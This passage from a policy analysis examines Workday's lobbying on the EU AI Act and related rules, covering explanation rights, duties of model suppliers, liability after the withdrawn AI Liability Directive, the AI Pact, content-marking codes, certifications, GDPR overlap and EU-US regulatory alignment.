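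Gray and Rice acknowledge that large language models cannot always reliably explain why they produced a particular result. When a model cannot, Gray and Rice want the employer to describe the types of information that influenced the output, the output's role in the decision and the factors a human reviewer considered. In this case no human reviewed the application, because the recruiter never opened it. The guide puts candidate ranking in the category where AI advises and people decide, but it also notes that an early screening step can effectively determine the result for the applicants it removes. The retailer had a person in charge of hiring, but the ranking still decided this application.

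According to the guide, the Act does not require anyone to reconstruct a model's exact internal reasoning. That is probably right, but "main elements of the decision" should mean more than a list of the data the tool used. Courts have not yet settled how much more. The Act itself also sets no large fines for breaching Article 86, so penalties for a poor explanation will depend on national law.

Workday owes this applicant no explanation under either scheme, which is what it wanted in 2021. The applicant can't demand Workday's test reports either. Those reports must be included in the technical documentation, which market surveillance authorities can see. The Act also gives national bodies that enforce equality law a way to obtain it. An applicant who suspects bias may therefore do better by complaining to one of these bodies than by arguing with the retailer.

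### Models from other companies

The 2021 paper divided duties only between producers and deployers. Workday also has a third role, which it calls "downstream provider", in which it is itself a customer that needs information from a supplier.

If Workday's ranking tool uses another company's language model to interpret CVs, Workday is still the tool's provider and must document its accuracy, manage its risks and tell employers about its limits. But Workday will not have chosen the model's training data and may not know how the supplier tested the model. It can test the finished tool for bias, but without information from the supplier it may struggle to find the cause of a problem or predict what a model update will do. Employers have much the same difficulty with Workday's software.

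This is probably why Workday made suggestions on model transparency to the negotiators in 2023. Morse explained them only briefly, calling transparency "a crucial factor" in businesses' use of these models. He did not publish the suggested wording, so we can compare only the general aim with the final law.

Article 53 largely meets that aim. The supplier must give companies that plan to integrate its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum this information must cover, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers may still protect trade secrets. Many open-source models are exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk. Following a code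 of practice is one way for suppliers to show that they comply.

Article 53 requires suppliers to inform companies that integrate their models into AI systems, but not employers that only use the finished tools. Morse had initially expected transparency for both "downstream providers and deployers". Employers instead have to rely on the tool's provider, which passes on what it knows through the instructions required by Article 13.

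The minimum list of information that suppliers must give downstream companies also omits their methods for detecting bias in training data, which would be especially useful for hiring software. Annex XI requires suppliers to describe these methods, where applicable, but the description goes into a file for the authorities. Workday could argue that it needs this information to meet its own duties, which is the general test under Article 53, or it could ask for it in its contract.

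Workday could become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one heavily. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for the modification of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting a large model to personnel work would normally take far less, so Workday is likely to remain a customer for general-purpose models.

Gray and Rice include model suppliers in their description of the industry, but their recommendations are mainly for developers and deployers. They advise both to review whatever information a supplier makes available. Workday went further in Brussels, asking for the law to require suppliers to provide that information.

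### Liability for discriminatory results

The Act sets duties for each company, but it does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation. When Workday wrote its white paper, the Commission was considering changes to the burden of proof and strict liability for high-risk AI, which would make companies pay for harm without proof of fault. Workday called new rules "premature", citing few reports of harm and little case law. It added that product liability had traditionally dealt with health and safety risks, which it said standalone software did not pose. It accepted that the area needed monitoring.

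The Commission nevertheless proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the AI output that did the harm. The Commission said the directive would make it easier to bring cases such as those over discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. There is no sign that Workday had a part in this, and its 2023 policy paper does not discuss liability.

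The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI and cloud software, so lawmakers rejected Workday's view on this point. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data files. Under the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who loses a job offer because of a biased ranking therefore cannot normally use the directive against Workday.

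An applicant's main remaining claim is against the employer, under EU equality law. If the applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. To do so, it may need Workday's records and test results, which makes its contract with Workday important. The employer may also try to recover its losses from Workday under that contract. National law may allow a direct claim against a vendor, but without the AI Liability Directive, no EU rule makes the evidence easier to obtain. Workday has so far got most of what it wanted on liability for hiring software.

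An American court is considering whether job applicants can hold the vendor responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age, sex and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed against Workday for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge was ruling on the pleadings and did not find that Workday had discriminated. The most recent ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, from July, denied Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims. Workday's defence resembles its policy argument of 2021. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in November that it "made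 none of the decisions they challenge" and that customers switch on and configure the tools themselves. It also argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim. On 9 March 2027, the judge will hear Workday's request to stop the applicants from suing as a group.

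## Codes of practice, standards and consistency with other rules

The AI Act often sets a goal without specifying how to meet it. For example, a high-risk hiring tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Companies must find the practical detail in codes of practice, technical standards and official guidance, some of which do not exist yet. Workday wants these rules to be lighter where the risk is lower, and compatible with data protection law and the rules of other countries.

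### The AI Pact

The European Commission created the AI Pact to encourage companies to prepare for the Act before all of its duties apply. One part is a network, open to anyone, whose members attend webinars and share their practices. The other is a set of voluntary pledges for companies that develop or use AI. The first companies signed in September 2024, and more than 230 have now done so, including Workday, which joined that year. Each promises at least to:

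- adopt an AI governance strategy and work towards complying with the Act;
- identify and map its AI systems that are likely to count as high-risk;
- promote awareness of AI and AI literacy among its staff.

More than half of the companies made further pledges on matters such as human oversight and deepfake labelling. The Commission's public list contains only names, so it does not show whether Workday made any of these further pledges.

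The pledges are not legally binding. The Commission invited companies to report on their progress in December 2025, but a company that breaks a pledge risks only its reputation. Signing does not exempt a company from any part of the Act or count as evidence that its products comply.

Workday was already doing much of what it promised in the Pact. It says it has run a responsible AI programme since 2022, and it trains its staff under the name "EverydayAI". It also says it has mapped its risk reviews to Annex III. The second pledge requires a company to make such a map but not to publish it. Customers would learn more from a public list of Workday's high-risk features than from its signature. Signing the Pact hardly distinguishes Workday from its competitors, since Salesforce and SAP have signed too.

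### Codes of practice

On AI-generated content, Workday mainly asks policymakers to treat "materially deceptive content, such as deepfake video" differently from "lower-risk business-to-business text". Article 50 of the Act already does this in part, with separate rules for hidden marks and visible labels.

Providers of generative AI systems must put a machine-readable mark, which people may not notice, in the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. Deployers must add a visible label only to deepfakes and to text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, as Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) explained in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

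The rule on visible labels is therefore close to what Workday wants, since an employer that generates an internal training plan does not have to label it. The rule on hidden marks does not exempt business text, but it does exempt tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. A tool that corrects the grammar of a job advertisement would be exempt, but one that writes the whole advertisement from a few keywords probably would not.

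The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* follows the same division. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. Its section for providers covers text as well as audio, images and video. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version of June 2026 drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but goes into more detail on technical requirements and labels. The experts could not have exempted business text, because Article 50 covers text.

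Workday has a reasonable case. Text is harder to mark than video, since a short passage has little room for a hidden signal and a user can remove it by rewriting. An accountant who reads an AI summary inside Workday's software also knows where it came from. But "business-to-business" describes who buys the software, and the text may be read by someone else, such as a job applicant who receives a rejection letter that a retailer wrote with it. An exemption for text that stays inside the customer's systems would fit Workday's reasoning better.

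Model suppliers may do some of the marking. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that marking makes AI writing worse. A company that builds on a model with built-in marking would still have to check that the marks survive in its own product.

A separate code from July 2025 helps suppliers of general-purpose models meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter is the most useful to Workday as a downstream provider, but Workday does not mention the code in its 2026 post on its priorities for the Act. Signatories discuss how the code is applied with the AI Office in a task force. Uuk reported that their July 2026 meeting covered the copyright chapter and the safety and security chapter.

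### Standards and Workday's certificates

In its 2021 white paper, Workday urged governments to let companies show that they comply with AI law by following technical standards. It added that standards help smaller companies most, since these companies may lack the expertise to develop their own methods. The Act adopts a narrower version of this idea. Workday had in mind the work of global bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as well as NIST, but under the Act a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard. The Commission requests such standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the presumption begins once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

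ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, not a harmonised standard under the Act. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, keep records and correct its mistakes. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act's requirements, by contrast, apply to each high-risk system, and lawmakers have already decided that the harms that matter are those to health, safety and fundamental rights.

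| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Two global standards bodies | A US government agency | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | An organisation's handling of AI risks | The Act's own requirements |
| Outside check | Audit by a certification body | No official scheme, but private firms offer assessments | Not required for hiring tools |
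| Legal effect under the Act | No presumption of compliance | No presumption of compliance | Presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers |

In June 2025, Workday announced that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification and an independent attestation that its programme aligned with the NIST framework (Workday, 2025). Two private firms, Schellman and Coalfire, carried out the assessments. A Coalfire executive said that Workday had explained the design of its programme and supplied evidence of its risk practices, so the assessment went beyond reading company policies.

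The announcement does not mention the AI Act, but by May 2026 Workday was presenting the two results as assurance that it was ready for the Act, according to Techzine. They are good evidence that Workday has the staff, records and procedures it would need to comply. But before Workday can sell a new high-risk hiring tool under the Act, it will also need technical documentation, test results and a conformity assessment for that tool. The announcement names no product and gives no test results, so Workday's claim that the certificates address "any concerns" about how it deals with risks to rights and safety is too strong.

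Workday describes its own standard of governance as "EU AI Act-ready", a phrase with no legal definition. Most of the harmonised standards are still missing, so no company can yet show that it follows the full set. Workday supported timelines that took account of the missing standards, but other businesses worried about the uncertainty. FEDIL's *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from Luxembourg's industry federation, objected to making the rules depend on "the uncertain availability of technical standards". Lawmakers eventually chose a fixed date for the high-risk duties, which was closer to FEDIL's view.

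### Data protection and workplace law

A hiring tool must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as the AI Act, and Workday wants better guidance on how the two fit together. One difficulty is that they divide responsibility differently. Under the GDPR, an employer is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and Workday is the "processor", which handles the data on the employer's behalf. The employer therefore has most of the GDPR duties, whereas Workday, as the provider of a high-risk tool, has most of the duties under the AI Act.

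This can cause practical problems. Workday must examine its training data for possible bias, but the GDPR strictly limits the use of data such as ethnic origin. The Act also sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while the GDPR forbids employers to keep personal data longer than necessary. Guidance could clarify how long employers may keep the logs. According to an article on Mondaq, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, planned to issue joint guidelines in 2026, so Workday's request is fairly uncontroversial.

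Workday's opposition to further AI laws is more contentious. It argues that overlapping rules would add complexity "without improving outcomes", and that the EU should instead enforce the existing Act consistently across member states and through the AI Office. Consistent enforcement would benefit a company that sells the same software throughout the EU, since differing national interpretations could force it to maintain several versions.

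DIGITALEUROPE's *AI in the workplace* (2025) makes a similar argument in more detail. The paper does not name the member companies that contributed, so it is not evidence that Workday helped draft it. DIGITALEUROPE lists directives on working time, equal treatment, health and safety, and employee consultation, and concludes that workers already have strong protection. If a study finds gaps, DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to clarify existing laws first. It also warns that differing national versions of a new directive could raise costs, especially for small companies.

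DIGITALEUROPE also argued that nobody could judge the Act's full effect in the workplace until a couple of years after the high-risk duties began, which was then due to happen in August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed those duties, so the same reasoning would delay a judgment until about the end of 2029. The postponed duties include some of the protections in its paper, such as human oversight of high-risk tools.

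Trade unions want a separate law because the AI Act mainly regulates products and their use. The ETUC has called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work since 2022. The Act's duty to inform workers does not require employers to negotiate over whether to introduce a system. Britain's TUC made a related argument in its *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, asking for strong collective bargaining rights alongside regulation and enforcement. Article 2(11) of the Act expressly allows the EU and its member states to adopt laws that protect workers better.

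Research from the European Trade Union Institute adds to the unions' case, although it concerns the GDPR. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied proposed GDPR changes to four past disputes. In one, six Uber drivers requested data about how the platform's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. An Amsterdam appeal court upheld their claims in 2023. Under the proposed changes, Uber could argue that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute, which might be a ground for refusing their request.

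In a related case, four drivers challenged the deactivation of their Uber accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. DIGITALEUROPE says the GDPR "guarantees that humans remain in control" of workplace decisions, but these drivers had to go to court to enforce that protection. The institute's predictions depend on how courts would read amendments still before the Parliament. Even so, it is harder to argue that existing law is sufficient while the EU considers whether to weaken it.

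Workday is right that a new law repeating the Act's requirements on documentation or testing would be wasteful. But a right to negotiate over AI at work would not repeat anything in the Act, and Workday has not explained why workers should not have one.

Workday's position is more moderate than that of some employers. The German employers' confederation, BDA, said in *AI at work* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus had to go further to bring real relief in employment matters. In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposed both the delay and a plan to stop registering systems that companies themselves consider not to be high-risk. The registration requirement survived in a reduced form. Workday supported the delay, but in its 2026 post it did not ask lawmakers to repeal any of the Act's duties.

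### The case for compatible rules in Europe and the United States

Workday also wants to avoid conflicting rules between countries. Its 2021 white paper called on the EU and the United States to find a "middle ground" and make their AI rules as interoperable as possible. It did not ask for identical laws, which it said would ignore important political, cultural and historical differences. With interoperable rules, a company could use much of the same testing and documentation in both places. Workday argued that contradictory rules would obstruct trade and research, and could make AI less safe by preventing developers from using data from several countries.

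At the time, the United States had little comparable to the coming AI Act. Workday says it led an effort in Congress to call for a voluntary risk framework, and that the resulting language went into several bills, including the defence authorisation act for 2021. NIST then began work on its AI Risk Management Framework. Workday (2021) told the agency that the framework could give companies a "common grammar" for describing how they manage risk, and might help them comply with the AI Act. It also asked NIST to cover governance, including the role of senior managers.

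NIST published the framework in January 2023, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function matches Workday's request, although NIST also consulted many other organisations. A company can use the framework to organise work that the AI Act also requires, such as identifying risks and testing for them. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum score, so it cannot replace a binding law. In June 2023, Morse called on Congress to pass one, warning that its inaction would stand out more as other governments legislated.

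In 2021, Workday endorsed the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. NIST and the EU later adopted similar definitions. Jeppesen sits on the OECD's expert group on AI risk, which gives Workday a way to contribute to later work of this kind, though the OECD notes that contributors' views are their own.

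### Submissions to other governments

Morse said in 2023 that Workday was taking part in AI policy discussions in Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK. Its position is clearest in Singapore, where the data protection commission was drafting guidelines on the use of personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. In its *Comments on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2023), Workday mainly asked that the guidelines state the difference between developers and deployers and recommend impact assessments as an additional tool. It also asked the commission not to describe certain AI suppliers as "data intermediaries", Singapore's term for processors, because a software company can be both a processor and an AI developer.

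Workday's requests in Australia were broader. The government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023. That October, Leahy (2023), Workday's public sector director for Australia and New Zealand, set out the company's views in *Unleashing AI with mature, risk-based regulation*. He recommended a risk framework aligned with those of the EU and the United States. As Workday had in the United States, he also advised adopting impact assessments and waiting before requiring third-party audits.

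Leahy said tools used to hire, promote or dismiss people deserved close examination. But he also wanted regulators to focus on fully automated tools that replace human decisions, rather than tools that assist people. That would differ significantly from the EU's approach to CV-ranking tools, so Australia could not have followed both parts of Leahy's advice for them. Workday seems to have wanted alignment with the EU's general approach more than with its rules on hiring.

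Eunice Lim, a Workday corporate affairs director, later welcomed the Australian government's interim response in an article for Ausbiz Media. She wrote that it "echoed themes consistent with" Workday's advocacy, including a risk-based approach. Parliament of Australia records show that Workday also made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into digital workplaces.

There is less evidence about Workday's advocacy in Canada. Lobbied, a website that reproduces lobbying records, lists the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the company's experience with AI laws elsewhere among Workday's lobbying subjects. The entry does not list the changes Workday wanted. The law professor Teresa Scassa told a parliamentary committee that the bill failed in January 2025, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Morse gave no details of Workday's discussions in the UK.

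### How far the EU and the United States have converged

The EU and the US have aligned their concepts of AI more than their laws. They use similar definitions of AI, and both the AI Act and the NIST framework call for more care where the risk is greater. In December 2022 they also agreed on a joint roadmap for trustworthy AI, which led to a shared list of technical terms. This makes it easier for a company like Workday to run one internal programme for both markets.

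Legal duties still differ widely between the EU and the United States. The EU has a general AI law with large fines, while the United States has no federal equivalent and relies on older laws, such as those against discrimination, and on state and city rules. Hiring rules also differ on who checks a tool. New York City requires an independent bias audit every year for the automated hiring tools its law covers, whereas the AI Act lets the provider assess its own tool. An employer that uses the same Workday product in New York and Dublin may therefore need an outside auditor for the New York office and, from December 2027, a provider's declaration of conformity for the Dublin office.
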